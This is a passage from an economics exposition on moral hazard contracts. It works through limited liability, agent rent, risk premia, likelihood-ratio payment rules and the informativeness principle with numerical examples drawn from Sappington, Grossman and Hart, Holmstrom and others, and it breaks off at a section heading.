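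The project succeeds with probability p at a cost to the agent of 5p². To implement p = 0.6, the payment after success, w_S, must exceed the payment after failure, w_F, by his marginal cost, which is 6. His expected pay is then w_F + 0.6 × 6 = w_F + 3.6. Since the work costs him 1.8 and his outside option is worth nothing, the principal can set w_F = −1.8 and w_S = 4.2. The agent therefore pays her 1.8 if the project fails and receives 4.2 if it succeeds, so his expected pay is 1.8.

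*Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Krähmer, 2026) describes such contracts as a lump sum plus an amount for each outcome that covers its marginal cost. These amounts provide the incentives, and the lump sum only divides the surplus. In the example, the lump sum is −1.8.

### Selling the project to the agent

The same contract can be described more simply as selling the project to the agent for 1.8. Success is worth 6 and failure is worth 0, so he ends up with 4.2 or −1.8. As the owner, he maximises 6p − 5p², which is the total surplus, and picks p = 0.6 without any further incentive. The principal gets 1.8 for certain, and the agent, who is risk neutral, bears all the risk. Laffont and Martimort set the price in the same way, at the project's expected value minus the agent's cost of effort.

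A sale implements only the target that maximises total surplus, but other targets are also cheap to implement if the agent has enough wealth to pay the principal after failure. For p = 0.4, the bonus must be 4. Payments to the agent of −0.8 after failure and 3.2 after success average 0.8, which equals the agent's cost of effort. The principal keeps 0.8 after failure and 2.8 after success, so her payoff still depends on the outcome.

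Sappington (1983), in *Limited Liability Contracts*, notes that an agent who gets bad news after a sale may be better off breaking the contract, and that the classic result assumes institutions that stop him. Alternatively, the agent could pay the price when he signs, if he has the money.

If he doesn't, a loan may not be enough. Suppose the agent has nothing and borrows the price of 1.8, promising to repay D if the project succeeds. He can't repay anything if it fails, because a failed project earns nothing. He keeps only 6 − D after success, so he chooses p = (6 − D)/10, and the lender gets back D(6 − D)/10 on average. The most this can be is 0.9, at D = 3, so a lender who wants to break even will lend at most half the price. Insurance has a similar problem. Sappington argues that if an outsider with the same information could profitably insure the agent's income, the principal could have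 profited by putting that insurance into the contract herself.

### A floor at zero

Many contracts limit how much one party can lose. Sappington's examples include bankruptcy clauses, terms that permit breach under certain conditions, and corporate charters that limit a shareholder's loss to the value of the shares.

When pay cannot fall below zero, the principal pays 0 after failure. The bonus for success must still be 6, so she pays 6 after success. Her expected payment is 3.6 and the agent's effort cost is 1.8, so he keeps a rent of 1.8.

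The principal can't get the same result with a smaller bonus. A bonus of 3 for success would pay the agent 1.8 on average if he chose p = 0.6, just enough to cover his cost of effort. But he would choose p = 0.3 instead, where he expects to receive 0.9 and his effort costs only 0.45.

The rent transfers surplus from the principal to the agent without reducing it. The agent does exactly what he would have done if he were wealthy, and the project still produces a surplus of 1.8. All of it now goes to him because the principal pays out 6 whenever the project earns 6. She would do better with a lower target.

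### How much wealth is enough

Most agents are somewhere between having nothing and having unlimited wealth. Suppose the floor is −ℓ, so the agent can lose up to ℓ. Under flexible choice with smooth, monotone costs, we can work out exactly which targets are cheap from the condition that Georgiadis and colleagues derived for each outcome. With a risk-neutral agent it becomes

w(x) = c_μ*(x) + m for every outcome x that the target produces,

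where c_μ*(x) is the marginal cost of x and m is a constant. Marginal cost is zero at the lowest output and at least zero everywhere else. The floor therefore requires m ≥ −ℓ.

This is true even if the target never produces the lowest output. The payment for that output must not exceed m, or the agent would be tempted to produce it, and it cannot be below −ℓ. In the running example, the principal must offer at least 10 more for success than for failure to make success certain. With a floor at zero, she pays at least 10 for work that costs the agent 5, even though he never fails and so she never makes the payment that the floor restricts.

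Now let M(μ*) = Σ μ*(x) c_μ*(x) be the expected marginal cost of the target. The agent's expected pay is M(μ*) + m, and he signs if

M(μ*) + m − C(μ*) ≥ U₀.

The principal picks the smallest m that satisfies this constraint and the floor. The implementation cost is therefore the larger of two numbers:

K(μ*) = max{ C(μ*) + U₀, M(μ*) − ℓ }.

The first number is the first-best cost. It follows that the target is cheap exactly when

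U₀ + ℓ ≥ M(μ*) − C(μ*).

If the inequality fails, the agent's rent is the shortfall, M(μ*) − C(μ*) − U₀ − ℓ. So the principal only needs to compare the agent's wealth plus his outside option, ℓ + U₀, with the target's expected marginal cost minus its total cost, M(μ*) − C(μ*).

In the running example, expected marginal cost is p × 10p = 10p² and total cost is 5p². The target is cheap if U₀ + ℓ ≥ 5p², which equals 1.8 at p = 0.6. If the agent can lose at most 0.8 (ℓ = 0.8) and has no outside option (U₀ = 0), U₀ + ℓ is 1.0 too low. The table shows this case and several others.

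| Target p | Wealth ℓ | Outside option U₀ | Pay after failure / success | Expected pay | First-best cost | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 / 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 / 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 / 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 / 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent's wealth and a good outside option both remove the rent, but only wealth saves the principal money. Each unit of wealth lets her lower every payment by one unit until the rent is gone. A better outside option leaves the payments unchanged and raises the first-best cost to their level, because she would have to pay the agent more even if she could observe what he does. In the fourth row, she still pays 3.6, but the agent gains no more from working for her than he could get elsewhere.

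A modest target helps by shrinking the gap. An agent who can lose only 0.8 is too poor for p = 0.6 to be implemented cheaply, but every target up to p = 0.4 is cheap to implement with him. If the agent's wealth is 5 or more, every target in the example is cheap.

### Why the gap depends on convexity

The contract pays the agent his marginal cost at the target for every unit of success probability, but the earlier units cost him less, and he keeps the difference as rent. In the running example, he gets 6 per unit, and his marginal cost at a success probability of z is 10z. His rent is the integral of 6 − 10z from z = 0 to z = 0.6, which is 1.8. Georgiadis and colleagues write the rent as a similar integral when costs are an increasing, convex function of an average. In the earlier example with three outputs, payments of 0, 1.8 and 5.4 averaged 1.62 and the target cost the agent 0.81, so he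 would have had a rent of 0.81 under a floor at zero.

Comparing three agents for whom p = 0.6 has the same total cost shows how much the shape of the cost function matters. None of them has any wealth or outside option.

| Agent's cost | Total cost at p = 0.6 | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3p | 1.8 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5p² | 1.8 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| (25/3)p³ | 1.8 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

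The principal would pay all three agents the same if she could observe their choices, but when she can't, the third costs her three times as much as the first.

The gap M(μ*) − C(μ*) is never negative. Suppose the agent chooses the target with probability t and the lowest output, which costs him nothing, with probability 1 − t. As t goes from 0 to 1, his cost rises from 0 to C(μ*), so its average slope is C(μ*). Its slope at t = 1 is M(μ*). Because his cost is convex in t, its final slope is at least as large as its average slope, so M(μ*) ≥ C(μ*). The two are equal only if his cost is linear in t.

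They are therefore equal for every target if costs are linear, meaning that C(μ) = Σ φ(x) μ(x) for some function φ. Each outcome x then has its own cost φ(x). Krähmer interprets this as an agent who can produce a random output only by randomising over deterministic ones. The principal pays φ(x) after outcome x, so the agent breaks even whatever the outcome. Every target can therefore be implemented cheaply, even if the agent has no wealth. Georgiadis and colleagues observe that the same contract is then the cheapest for every target.

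The drawback of a contract that implements every distribution is that the agent is indifferent among all his options, including doing nothing. With a bonus of 3, the first agent in the table is as happy with p = 0 as with p = 0.6, and if the principal raises the bonus to 3.01, he makes success certain. She can therefore give him a strict reason to choose certain success at almost exactly its first-best cost. For any probability between 0 and 1, she relies on him to choose her target even though he gains nothing by doing so.

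Krähmer also proves that the gap does not shrink when we add another convex cost to the agent's cost function, because the gap for the sum is the sum of the two gaps, and neither is negative. This result holds the target fixed. It does not imply that the rent at the efficient target rises, because changing the costs also changes which target is efficient.

If costs are not monotone, the lowest marginal cost may be at an outcome other than the lowest output. The same reasoning works if we subtract this lowest marginal cost from M(μ*). The rent can then be many times the total cost. In the earlier example with relative entropy, the target (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) costs the agent only about 0.07. With a floor at zero, the principal has to pay him 0 for low output, about 0.92 for middle output and about 0.41 for high output. The average payment is 0.58, which leaves him a rent of about 0.51.

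### Two actions and the most telling outcome

The principal cannot choose how a flexible agent's pay varies with the outcome. If the agent has only two actions, she can choose which outcomes to reward, and some choices cost her much less than others.

Suppose the target action costs the agent c and leads to the distribution μ*, while a free action leads to μ₀. Payments cannot be negative, and his outside option is worth nothing. He chooses the target if

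Σ w(x) [μ*(x) − μ₀(x)] ≥ c.

Suppose the principal attaches a payment to outcome x that gives an agent who chooses the target one unit of expected pay. An agent who takes the free action expects μ₀(x)/μ*(x) from the same payment, because he reaches x with probability μ₀(x) instead of μ*(x). The payment therefore adds 1 − μ₀(x)/μ*(x) to the incentive to choose the target. This is largest at the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio μ*(x)/μ₀(x), which is the strongest evidence of the target action, so the cheapest contract pays only at that outcome.

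Let p be its probability under the target and q its probability under the free action. The payment has to be c/(p − q), and expected pay is cp/(p − q). Subtracting the cost c gives

rent = cq/(p − q).

Laffont and Martimort derive this formula. The rent also equals the agent's expected pay from taking the free action, since he could still receive the reward by luck.

For example, let the target cost 1.2 and give low, middle and high output with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The free action gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The likelihood ratios are 0.2, about 1.33 and 2.5, so high output is the most telling. These are three ways to implement the target:

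| Rewarded output | Payment | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle only | 12 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Middle and high equally | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| High only | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |

If a contract rewards middle output as well as high output, most of the money spent on rewarding middle output creates no incentive. Effort makes both more likely, but an idle agent produces middle output almost as often as a diligent one.

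The outcome that is the strongest evidence of effort need not be the most valuable, so pay rises with output only if the likelihood ratio does. In an example from Laffont and Martimort, effort makes three output levels equally likely, whereas without effort the probabilities are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The lowest and highest outputs are equally strong evidence of effort, so the principal can reward the lowest at no extra cost. She pays nothing for the middle output, even if it is worth more to her than the lowest.

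If the free action can never produce the rewarded outcome, q is zero and so is the rent. If it can do so only very rarely, the rent is small, though the payment may have to be very large. Evidence that the agent shirked is much less useful. If he can afford large penalties and some outcome can occur only when he shirks, the principal can reach the first best by threatening a severe punishment after that outcome, as Laffont and Martimort note, citing Mirrlees. When payments cannot be negative, the worst she can do is pay nothing, and in the cheapest contract she already pays nothing after almost every outcome.

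The agent's wealth and outside option affect the test as before. If the agent can lose ℓ, the principal lowers every payment by up to ℓ, and the target is cheap exactly when U₀ + ℓ ≥ cq/(p − q). In the example, U₀ + ℓ must be at least 0.8. Under flexible choice, the right-hand side depended on the convexity of costs. With two actions, it depends on how well the outcome separates them, so better evidence of which action the agent took lowers the rent.

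### When the first best survives a floor

Most work on the subject lies between these cases and has the agent choose a single level of effort from a continuous range. Park (1995), in *Incentive Contracting under Limited Liability*, studies how well a performance bonus can achieve the first best when the agent is too poor for a simple rental contract. Kim (1997), in *Limited Liability and Bonus Contracts*, derives a necessary and sufficient condition for a first-best contract to exist under limited liability, and shows that a bonus is the most efficient form of contract.

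Cong and Zhou (2021), in *Optimal Contract under Double Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, give a comparable condition for projects in which the principal works too. The argument is easier to follow if only the agent works. Let C(e) be his cost of effort e, and let r(x) be the rate at which the probability of x rises with effort, as a fraction of that probability. This is the likelihood ratio for a small change in effort. If the target effort is best for the agent, his marginal benefit equals his marginal cost:

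Σ μ(x) r(x) w(x) = C′(e).

If the contract is also cheap, his expected pay is Σ μ(x) w(x) = C(e) + U₀. Dividing the first equation by the second gives a weighted average of r(x) on the left, where the weight on each outcome is its share of expected pay. Because no payment is negative, no weight is negative either, so the average cannot exceed the highest value of r(x). A cheap contract can therefore exist only if

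highest r(x) ≥ C′(e) / (C(e) + U₀).

Under standard assumptions, including that r(x) rises with output, this condition is also sufficient, and the principal can use a bonus for reaching an output threshold. If the threshold is so low that the agent always gets the bonus, it gives him no incentive. Raising the threshold concentrates his pay on higher outputs, where r(x) is larger, so the weighted average of r(x) rises from zero towards the highest value of r(x). At some threshold, the average equals the required ratio.

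For the project that succeeds or fails, r is 1/p after success, so the condition is 1/p ≥ 10p/(5p² + U₀). This rearranges to U₀ ≥ 5p², the earlier test for an agent without wealth. The two tests match because an agent who chooses his effort is already fully flexible when there are only two outcomes.

Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, gives an example in which requiring payments to be at least zero costs the principal nothing. Output is the agent's effort a plus a random amount that is never negative and averages 1. Effort costs him a²/2, and his outside option is worth 1. Total surplus is largest at a = 1. The principal offers a bonus of 1.5 if output reaches 1. At an effort of 1, the agent is certain to get the bonus, and subtracting his effort cost of 0.5 leaves him with 1, the value of his outside option. Expected output is 2, so the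 principal keeps 0.5, as much as she could get if she observed his effort. Her best contract that pays a fixed share of output gives the agent about 73 per cent of it and leaves her about 0.46.

A bonus of 1 with the same threshold would also lead the agent to choose an effort of 1, and would leave him with 0.5. No contract with a floor at zero can implement this effort for an expected payment below 1, so an agent whose outside option was worth less than 0.5 would get a rent.

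The first-order approach cannot find Jiang's contract because the agent's payoff has a kink, not a stationary point, at a = 1. Beyond that point, more effort is costly to the agent and does not make the bonus more certain. Jiang gives a condition for threshold bonuses to be optimal that allows for kinks and includes the cases covered by Park and Kim.

Bonuses can also remain optimal when the principal does not know how able her workers are. *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts (2012)* adds unknown ability to hidden effort and limited liability. In this model, the principal does best by offering every worker the same bonus contract rather than a menu of contracts for different kinds of worker.

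### An agent who learns before he acts

In Sappington's model, the agent signs the contract, learns how productive he will be, and then decides how much to produce. The principal sees only the output. If the agent has enough wealth to cover any loss, she can still reach the first best by selling him the project, a result that Sappington credits to Harris and Raviv. As the owner, the agent produces the efficient amount whatever he learns about his productivity.

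Sappington illustrates the effect of a floor with two equally likely states. Producing x costs the agent x² in the bad state and x²/4 in the good one. The efficient outputs are 0.5 and 2, so the target distribution is an even chance of each. Expected surplus is 0.625, which is also the price at which the principal would sell the project to the agent if the agent's outside option is worth nothing.

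Now suppose the agent can walk away without penalty once he knows the state. The principal must pay at least 0.25 for an output of 0.5, since that is his cost in the bad state. In the good state the same output costs him only 0.0625, so he could produce 0.5 and keep 0.1875. To make him produce 2 instead, she has to pay his cost of 1 plus this 0.1875. His expected rent is half of 0.1875, or about 0.094.

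The principal can reduce this rent by asking for less output in the bad state, which makes it less attractive for the agent to pretend that the state is bad. Sappington shows that the principal always does this to some extent. Under the principal's preferred contract, output is efficient only in the most productive state and perhaps in some very unproductive ones.

The principal can again achieve the first best if the floor is low enough relative to the agent's outside option. In the example, the agent needs to put down a deposit of only 0.094 when he signs. The payments can then stay at 0.25 and 1.1875, and the deposit offsets his expected rent. The deposit is less than a sixth of the sale price, so an agent who is far too poor to buy the project may still be able to pay it.

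Sappington points out that the payment floor can also represent the agent's preferences. An agent might be risk neutral about payments above the floor but unable to bear any payment below it, so he would refuse a contract that carried any chance of one. The principal faces exactly the same problem with this agent as with one protected by limited liability. In this sense limited liability is an extreme form of risk aversion, with all of the aversion concentrated at the floor.

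## Risk aversion and the price of exposing the agent to risk

A risk-averse agent requires higher expected pay if his pay varies, and the principal has to vary his pay when she can't observe his choice. Hidden choice therefore costs her money even if no payment floor constrains her. Selling the project to the agent works when he is wealthy and risk-neutral, but here it would put all the risk on the only party who dislikes it.

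### Splitting the extra cost into premium and rent

With u(w) = √w, the payment that gives the agent a utility of v is v². His expected pay is the average of v², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

expected pay = (mean utility)² + variance of utility.

Utility here means the agent's utility from pay, before subtracting the cost of effort. The first term is the certainty equivalent of his pay, and the second is the risk premium.

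Suppose this agent can make the project succeed with probability p at a utility cost of 5p², the target is p = 0.6, and his outside option is worth 3. His mean utility from pay must be at least 1.8 + 3 = 4.8, and success must give him 6 more units of utility than failure. The principal meets both conditions with utilities of 1.2 after failure and 7.2 after success. The payments are the squares of these utilities, 1.44 and 51.84, and average 31.68. If she could observe his choice, she would pay a flat 4.8² = 23.04. The difference of 8.64 is the risk premium, which equals the variance of utility, 0.6 × 0.4 × 6².

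Both payments are above zero, so a floor at zero plays no part. Nor can the principal find a cheaper contract, because the agent's marginal cost fixes the gap of 6 and the gap fixes the variance. (She would not choose this target at such a price, but keeping it at 0.6 makes the cases comparable.)

If the outside option is worth 0, the floor on payments also raises the principal's cost. To leave the agent with no rent, she would have to give him a utility of −1.8 after failure, but the lowest she can give him is 0. She therefore pays 0 after failure and 36 after success, an average of 21.6, compared with a first-best cost of 3.24.

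This excess of 18.36 has two parts. The agent's mean utility from pay is 3.6, which a flat payment of 3.6² = 12.96 would also give him. The principal pays 8.64 more than that, and this is the risk premium. The remaining 12.96 − 3.24 = 9.72 is the cost in money of giving him a rent of 1.8 units of utility, the same rent the risk-neutral agent got.

| Outside option | Pay after failure / success | Expected pay | First-best cost | Risk premium | Cost of rent |
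|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 36 | 21.6 | 3.24 | 8.64 | 9.72 |
| 1.8 | 0 / 36 | 21.6 | 12.96 | 8.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.44 / 51.84 | 31.68 | 23.04 | 8.64 | 0 |

The same split works for any target under flexible choice with smooth, monotone costs. For this agent and a floor at zero, the implementation cost is

K(μ*) = (max{C(μ*) + U₀, M(μ*)})² + variance of c_μ*(x),

where M(μ*) is again the expected marginal cost of the target and x follows the target distribution. The rent disappears once U₀ ≥ M(μ*) − C(μ*), as it did for a risk-neutral agent without wealth. The premium stays, however good the outside option.

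The premium is the same in every row because the agent has square-root utility. In general, it depends on how well off he already is. If his utility were ln(1 + w), each one-unit increase in his outside option would multiply the premium by about 2.7, as long as the floor did not bind.

### Only the least-cost choice is cheap

Grossman and Hart proved that hidden choice makes the principal strictly worse off whenever the action she would choose in the first best is not the agent's least costly one. The first best requires full insurance, and a fully insured agent takes the least costly action. The same argument applies to any target, so flat pay implements the least costly action at its first-best cost, while every other action costs more to implement than it would in the first best.

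The result requires a risk-neutral principal and a strictly risk-averse agent whose ranking of gambles over money does not depend on his action. The model has finitely many outcomes, each with positive probability under every action. Grossman and Hart also proved that a cheapest contract exists in their model, so the principal cannot shrink the loss towards zero by using more and more elaborate contracts. With a continuum of outcomes, she sometimes can do so by threatening severe punishments.

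They also assume that the agent's utility falls without limit as his pay approaches some lowest level. The principal can then remove any rent by lowering the agent's utility by the same amount after every outcome. Square-root utility violates this assumption because it never falls below zero, which is why the agent with no outside option kept a rent. Cheap implementation still fails in that case, because the proof uses only the fact that flat pay gives no incentives.

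*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) reaches the same conclusion for an agent who chooses effort from a continuous range, provided the probability of each outcome varies smoothly with effort.

### Targets that expose a deviation

The need to expose the agent to risk depends largely on the assumption that every action can produce every outcome. Without it, the principal can pay the same amount for every outcome that the target can produce and less for any other. The agent then bears no risk if he chooses the target, and if he deviates, he may produce an outcome that reveals it.

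The simplest case is a target of certain success, p = 1, because any failure proves that the agent chose something else. Suppose the agent's outside option is worth 5. The principal pays 100 after success and nothing after failure, so the agent gets a utility of 10 if he succeeds. He maximises 10p − 5p², so he chooses p = 1 and receives 100 for certain. The principal therefore pays exactly the first-best cost, (5 + 5)². Harris and Raviv (1979) found more generally that the principal gains nothing from observing the agent's action if its result is certain or the agent is risk neutral.

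Their conclusion holds only if the principal can punish the agent enough. If his outside option were worth only 3, she would still have to pay 100 to make success certain, because she could not pay him less than zero for failure. The first-best cost would be 64, and the extra 36 would all be rent, since his pay would carry no risk.

The target's outcome can also be uncertain. In an example that Holmstrom takes from Gjesdal, output is the agent's effort plus a random amount distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Let effort a reduce the agent's utility by a², let the target be a = 1, and let the outside option give him a utility of 1. The principal pays 4 if output is at least 1 and nothing otherwise. At the target, output lies between 1 and 2, so the agent always receives 4, the first-best cost. If he lowers his effort to 0.9, he gains 0.19 units of utility from working less but has a 10 per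 cent chance of losing 2 units, an expected loss of 0.2, so he is worse off by 0.01 on average.

The same calculation gives a test for any target when pay cannot fall below zero. The flat payment is worth C(μ*) + U₀ to the agent. An alternative that costs him c does not tempt him if

(C(μ*) + U₀) × (probability of an outcome the target never produces) ≥ C(μ*) − c.

The target can be implemented cheaply if every alternative passes the test. An alternative always fails if it costs less than the target and produces only outcomes that the target also produces, which recovers Grossman and Hart's result.

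### When the premium is small

The premium may be small even when the principal cannot avoid it. In the project that succeeds or fails, the gap in utility is 10p, so the premium is p(1 − p)(10p)² = 100p³(1 − p), which is about 100p³ when p is small.

With an outside option of 3, the first-best cost is (3 + 5p²)². The principal would have to pay 9 of this even if the agent did nothing, so the first-best cost of the effort itself is 30p² + 25p⁴, or about 30p² for small p. As p falls, the premium shrinks faster than this cost.

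| Target p | First-best cost of the effort | Risk premium | Premium as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 3% |
| 0.06 | 0.108 | 0.020 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 0.64 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 5.44 | 3.84 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 14.04 | 8.64 | 62% |

Modest targets are nearly cheap in this example because they need only a small gap in utility, and because failure is almost certain, so the agent seldom receives the higher payment and his pay varies little. The second reason does not apply to every project. Suppose an idle agent succeeds half the time and raising p above 0.5 costs him 5(p − 0.5)². At p = 0.56, the first-best cost of the effort is 0.108 as before, but the premium is about 0.089, or 82 per cent of that cost. The share stays near 83 per cent for smaller improvements. The premium is still only 1 per cent of the agent's total pay of about 9, so whether the target counts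 as nearly cheap depends on whether the premium is compared with the cost of effort or with total pay.

Very ambitious targets can also be nearly cheap, because success is then almost certain. If the outside option is worth 5, so the floor never binds, the premium at p = 0.95 is about 4.3, compared with a first-best cost of about 65.5 for the effort. The premium is largest at p = 0.75, where it is about 10.5, and falls to zero at p = 1.

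### The cheapest way to spread the risk

The principal has no choice about how much risk the agent bears when there are only two outcomes, but with more outcomes and only two actions, the principal can choose how to distribute that risk across outcomes. As before, the target action costs the agent c and leads to μ*, and the other action costs nothing and leads to μ₀.

Raising the agent's utility after outcome x by a small amount δ costs δ/u′(w(x)) in extra pay, where u′ is his marginal utility, so expected pay under the target rises by μ*(x)δ/u′(w(x)). His expected utility from the target rises by μ*(x)δ, which makes him more willing to sign. His advantage from choosing the target over the free action changes by [μ*(x) − μ₀(x)]δ.

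Let λ be the money that one unit of slack in the participation constraint would save the principal, and let η be the same for the incentive constraint. Under the cheapest contract, the cost of the change must equal its benefit for every outcome, or she could save money by adjusting that payment. Dividing by μ*(x)δ gives

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + η [1 − μ₀(x)/μ*(x)].

The left side rises with pay. The bracket is positive for outcomes that the target makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. If η were zero, pay would be the same for every outcome and the agent would take the free action, so η must be positive. The principal therefore pays the agent most after the outcomes that are the strongest evidence of the target action.

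Holmstrom, building on Mirrlees, analysed the case where effort is continuous. There the bracket is replaced by r(x), the proportional rate at which the probability of x rises with effort. He interprets the condition as weighing the benefit of departing from flat pay at an outcome against the cost. The benefit, a stronger incentive, is larger when effort changes the outcome's probability a lot, and the cost is larger when the outcome is common.

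For square-root utility, 1/u′ equals 2v, so the agent's utility from pay is a straight-line function of the bracket. Solving for λ and η gives a simple formula:

risk premium = c²/V,

where V is the variance of the bracket when the agent chooses the target. The premium rises with the square of the cost the agent must be induced to bear, and falls as outcomes separate the two actions better.

The three-output example from the last section shows how this differs from the problem of a payment floor. The target costs 1.2 and gives low, middle and high output with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, while the free action gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The bracket is −4, 0.25 and 0.6 respectively. If the outside option is worth 1.8, mean utility is 3 and the first-best cost is 9.

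| Contract | Pay after low / middle / high | Expected pay | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward high output only | 1 / 1 / 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Punish low output only | 0.09 / 10.89 / 10.89 | 9.81 | 0.81 |
| Cheapest | 0.12 / 10.02 / 11.55 | 9.80 | 0.80 |

Rewarding only high output was the cheapest contract for a risk-neutral agent with a floor at zero, but it is by far the most expensive of these three for a risk-averse agent with a good outside option. Low output is five times as likely under the free action as under the target, so it is evidence of shirking, and an agent who chooses the target is seldom punished. A principal who already paid nothing after low output could not use this evidence. Here she can cut the agent's pay after low output, and that cut provides most of the incentive. If the outside option were below about 1.46, the floor would bind after low output and she would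 have to rely more on rewards. The condition would still govern the payments above the floor, as Hart and Holmstrom note.

Pay need not rise with output here either. In an example from Stole, low, middle and high output have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. Middle output is therefore the clearest sign of low effort. Suppose the agent's utility from pay is its square root and must average 3, and high effort lowers the agent's utility by 1. The cheapest payments that induce high effort are then about 7.84 for low output, 0.35 for middle output and 13.27 for high output.

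The cheapest contract follows the rules of statistical inference, even though the principal has nothing to infer. Pay depends only on the evidence that an outcome provides about effort, not on the outcome's physical size, so relabelling the outputs can make almost any shape of contract optimal, including a straight line. Hart and Holmstrom regard this looseness in the contract's shape as the theory's main weakness.

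With several alternative actions, the right-hand side has one bracket and one multiplier for each alternative, and the multiplier is zero for any alternative that does not tempt the agent. With continuous effort, the condition is valid only if deterring small changes in effort is enough to deter large ones too. Rogerson (1985) proved that this holds if r(x) rises with output and effort has diminishing returns in a particular sense. The second requirement is demanding, and Hart and Holmstrom knew of no case that meets both when output is effort plus noise.

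### What belongs in the contract

In an example from Holmstrom, a repairman's effort a gives him disutility a² and determines how long a machine runs. The running time x is exponentially distributed with mean a, and his utility from pay w is 2√w. To implement a = 0.5 with a mean utility from pay of 1, the principal would pay a flat 0.25 if she could observe his effort. When effort is hidden, the cheapest contract pays (x/2 + 0.25)², which averages 0.3125 because she must compensate him for the risk.

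Holmstrom then adds a second component, which the repairman cannot control and whose failure also stops the machine. Suppose it lasts 0.5 on average, like the first. If the principal cannot tell which component failed, she pays 4x², which averages 0.5. If she can, she pays x² when the repairman's component failed and (x + 0.5)² when the other one did, and her average payment is 0.375. Knowing which component failed halves the risk premium, from 0.25 to 0.125.

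Holmstrom's informativeness principle covers any extra signal y that both sides can observe and write into the contract. The signal is valuable exactly when it provides information about effort that output x does not. This means the likelihood term in the condition must vary with y for a given x.

Suppose a signal y gives no information about the agent's action beyond what output already gives. If pay varies with y, the principal can replace it, at each output, with its certainty equivalent. The agent's expected utility from every action is unchanged, so his incentives are too, and the principal no longer pays him a premium for bearing the risk in y.

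Suppose that y is informative but pay does not depend on it. The principal can raise pay slightly for values of y that suggest effort and lower it for the others, keeping average pay at each output the same. Since pay did not vary with y before, a small variation adds almost no risk premium but strengthens the incentive. She can then reduce the riskier variation of pay with output without weakening the overall incentive. Even a very noisy signal therefore has some value, if it is free.

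The principle can explain insurance deductibles. If a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage, the damage provides no further evidence of care. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest. Holmstrom also points out that the principal can save on monitoring by investigating only after bad results, or at random, since either signal is still informative.

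But the principle does not measure a signal's value, which may be too small to justify collecting it. The principle may also fail if the parties use only simple contracts, such as linear ones.

When a risk-neutral agent with a payment floor has two actions, his rent depends only on the outcome that is the strongest evidence of the target, so a new signal reduces the rent only if it produces still stronger evidence. A signal that only helps explain bad results therefore has no value here, although it may be the most useful signal when the agent is risk-averse and his pay can fall.

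### Why flexible choice leaves little to optimise

The informativeness principle helps a principal who can choose among contracts that implement the same target. But in the flexible-choice setting that Georgiadis and colleagues study, she can set only the overall level of the agent's utility, so she cannot change how the agent's risk is spread across outcomes.

The earlier comparison between an agent who chooses only his effort and a flexible one shows how much exposing the agent to risk can cost. The target for both is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over low, middle and high output, and producing it costs each agent 0.81 in utility. If both have square-root utility and an outside option of 2.19, their mean utility from pay is 3 and the first-best cost to the principal is 9.

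More effort raises the probabilities of middle and high output in the same proportion, so whether output is middle or high gives no evidence of effort. The cheapest contract for the first agent therefore pays him the same in both cases. His utility is 1.38 after low output and 4.62 after middle or high output, and the risk premium is about 2.62.

Under this contract, a flexible agent would never produce high output, because it takes him more effort than middle output and pays the same. To implement the target, the principal has to give him utilities of 1.38, 3.18 and 6.78. This raises the premium to about 4.18, and no other contract based on the same outcomes can implement the target with a lower premium.

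Hart and Holmstrom observed that the condition loses its predictive power as the agent gains more ways to change the distribution, because each one adds another multiplier. One half of the principle holds even when the agent is fully flexible. If a signal's distribution depends only on the output, making pay depend on the signal adds risk without adding incentive.

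## Rare extreme payments and why limits on pay matter

Grossman and Hart's proof that hidden choice raises the principal's cost when the agent is risk-averse assumes finitely many outcomes, each possible under every action. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) shows why such assumptions matter. Suppose some outcomes are far more likely if the agent shirks, and his utility has no lower bound. The principal can then threaten a punishment so harsh and so rare that his expected pay comes as close as she likes to the first-best cost, even though he dislikes risk.

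### From proof to near-proof

The simplest case is an outcome that cannot happen if the agent chooses the target distribution. In the earlier example with uniformly distributed noise, output could fall below 1 only if the agent shirked, so the principal could pay a flat wage and punish him only for outputs below 1.

Now suppose that the telltale outcome, say a breakdown, can also happen to an agent who does what the principal wants. It has probability p under the target and a higher probability q if he shirks, and the target costs him c more than shirking. A penalty after a breakdown deters him if it is at least c/(q − p) units of utility. At the target, the expected penalty is then

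cp/(q − p) = c/(L − 1), where L = q/p.

The expected penalty depends only on the likelihood ratio L. With c = 1, breakdown probabilities of 1 per cent and 10 per cent require a penalty of about 11, and the expected penalty is 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent, the penalty rises to 101 but the expected penalty falls to 0.01.

To keep the agent willing to sign, the principal must raise his flat pay until its utility covers the expected penalty. He never receives more than that flat payment, so his expected pay is at most

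u⁻¹(C(μ*) + U₀ + expected penalty).

As the expected penalty shrinks to zero, this bound falls to the first-best cost. L has no highest value in Mirrlees's example, but it does when there are finitely many outcomes, which limits how far the principal can reduce the expected penalty.

### Normally distributed output

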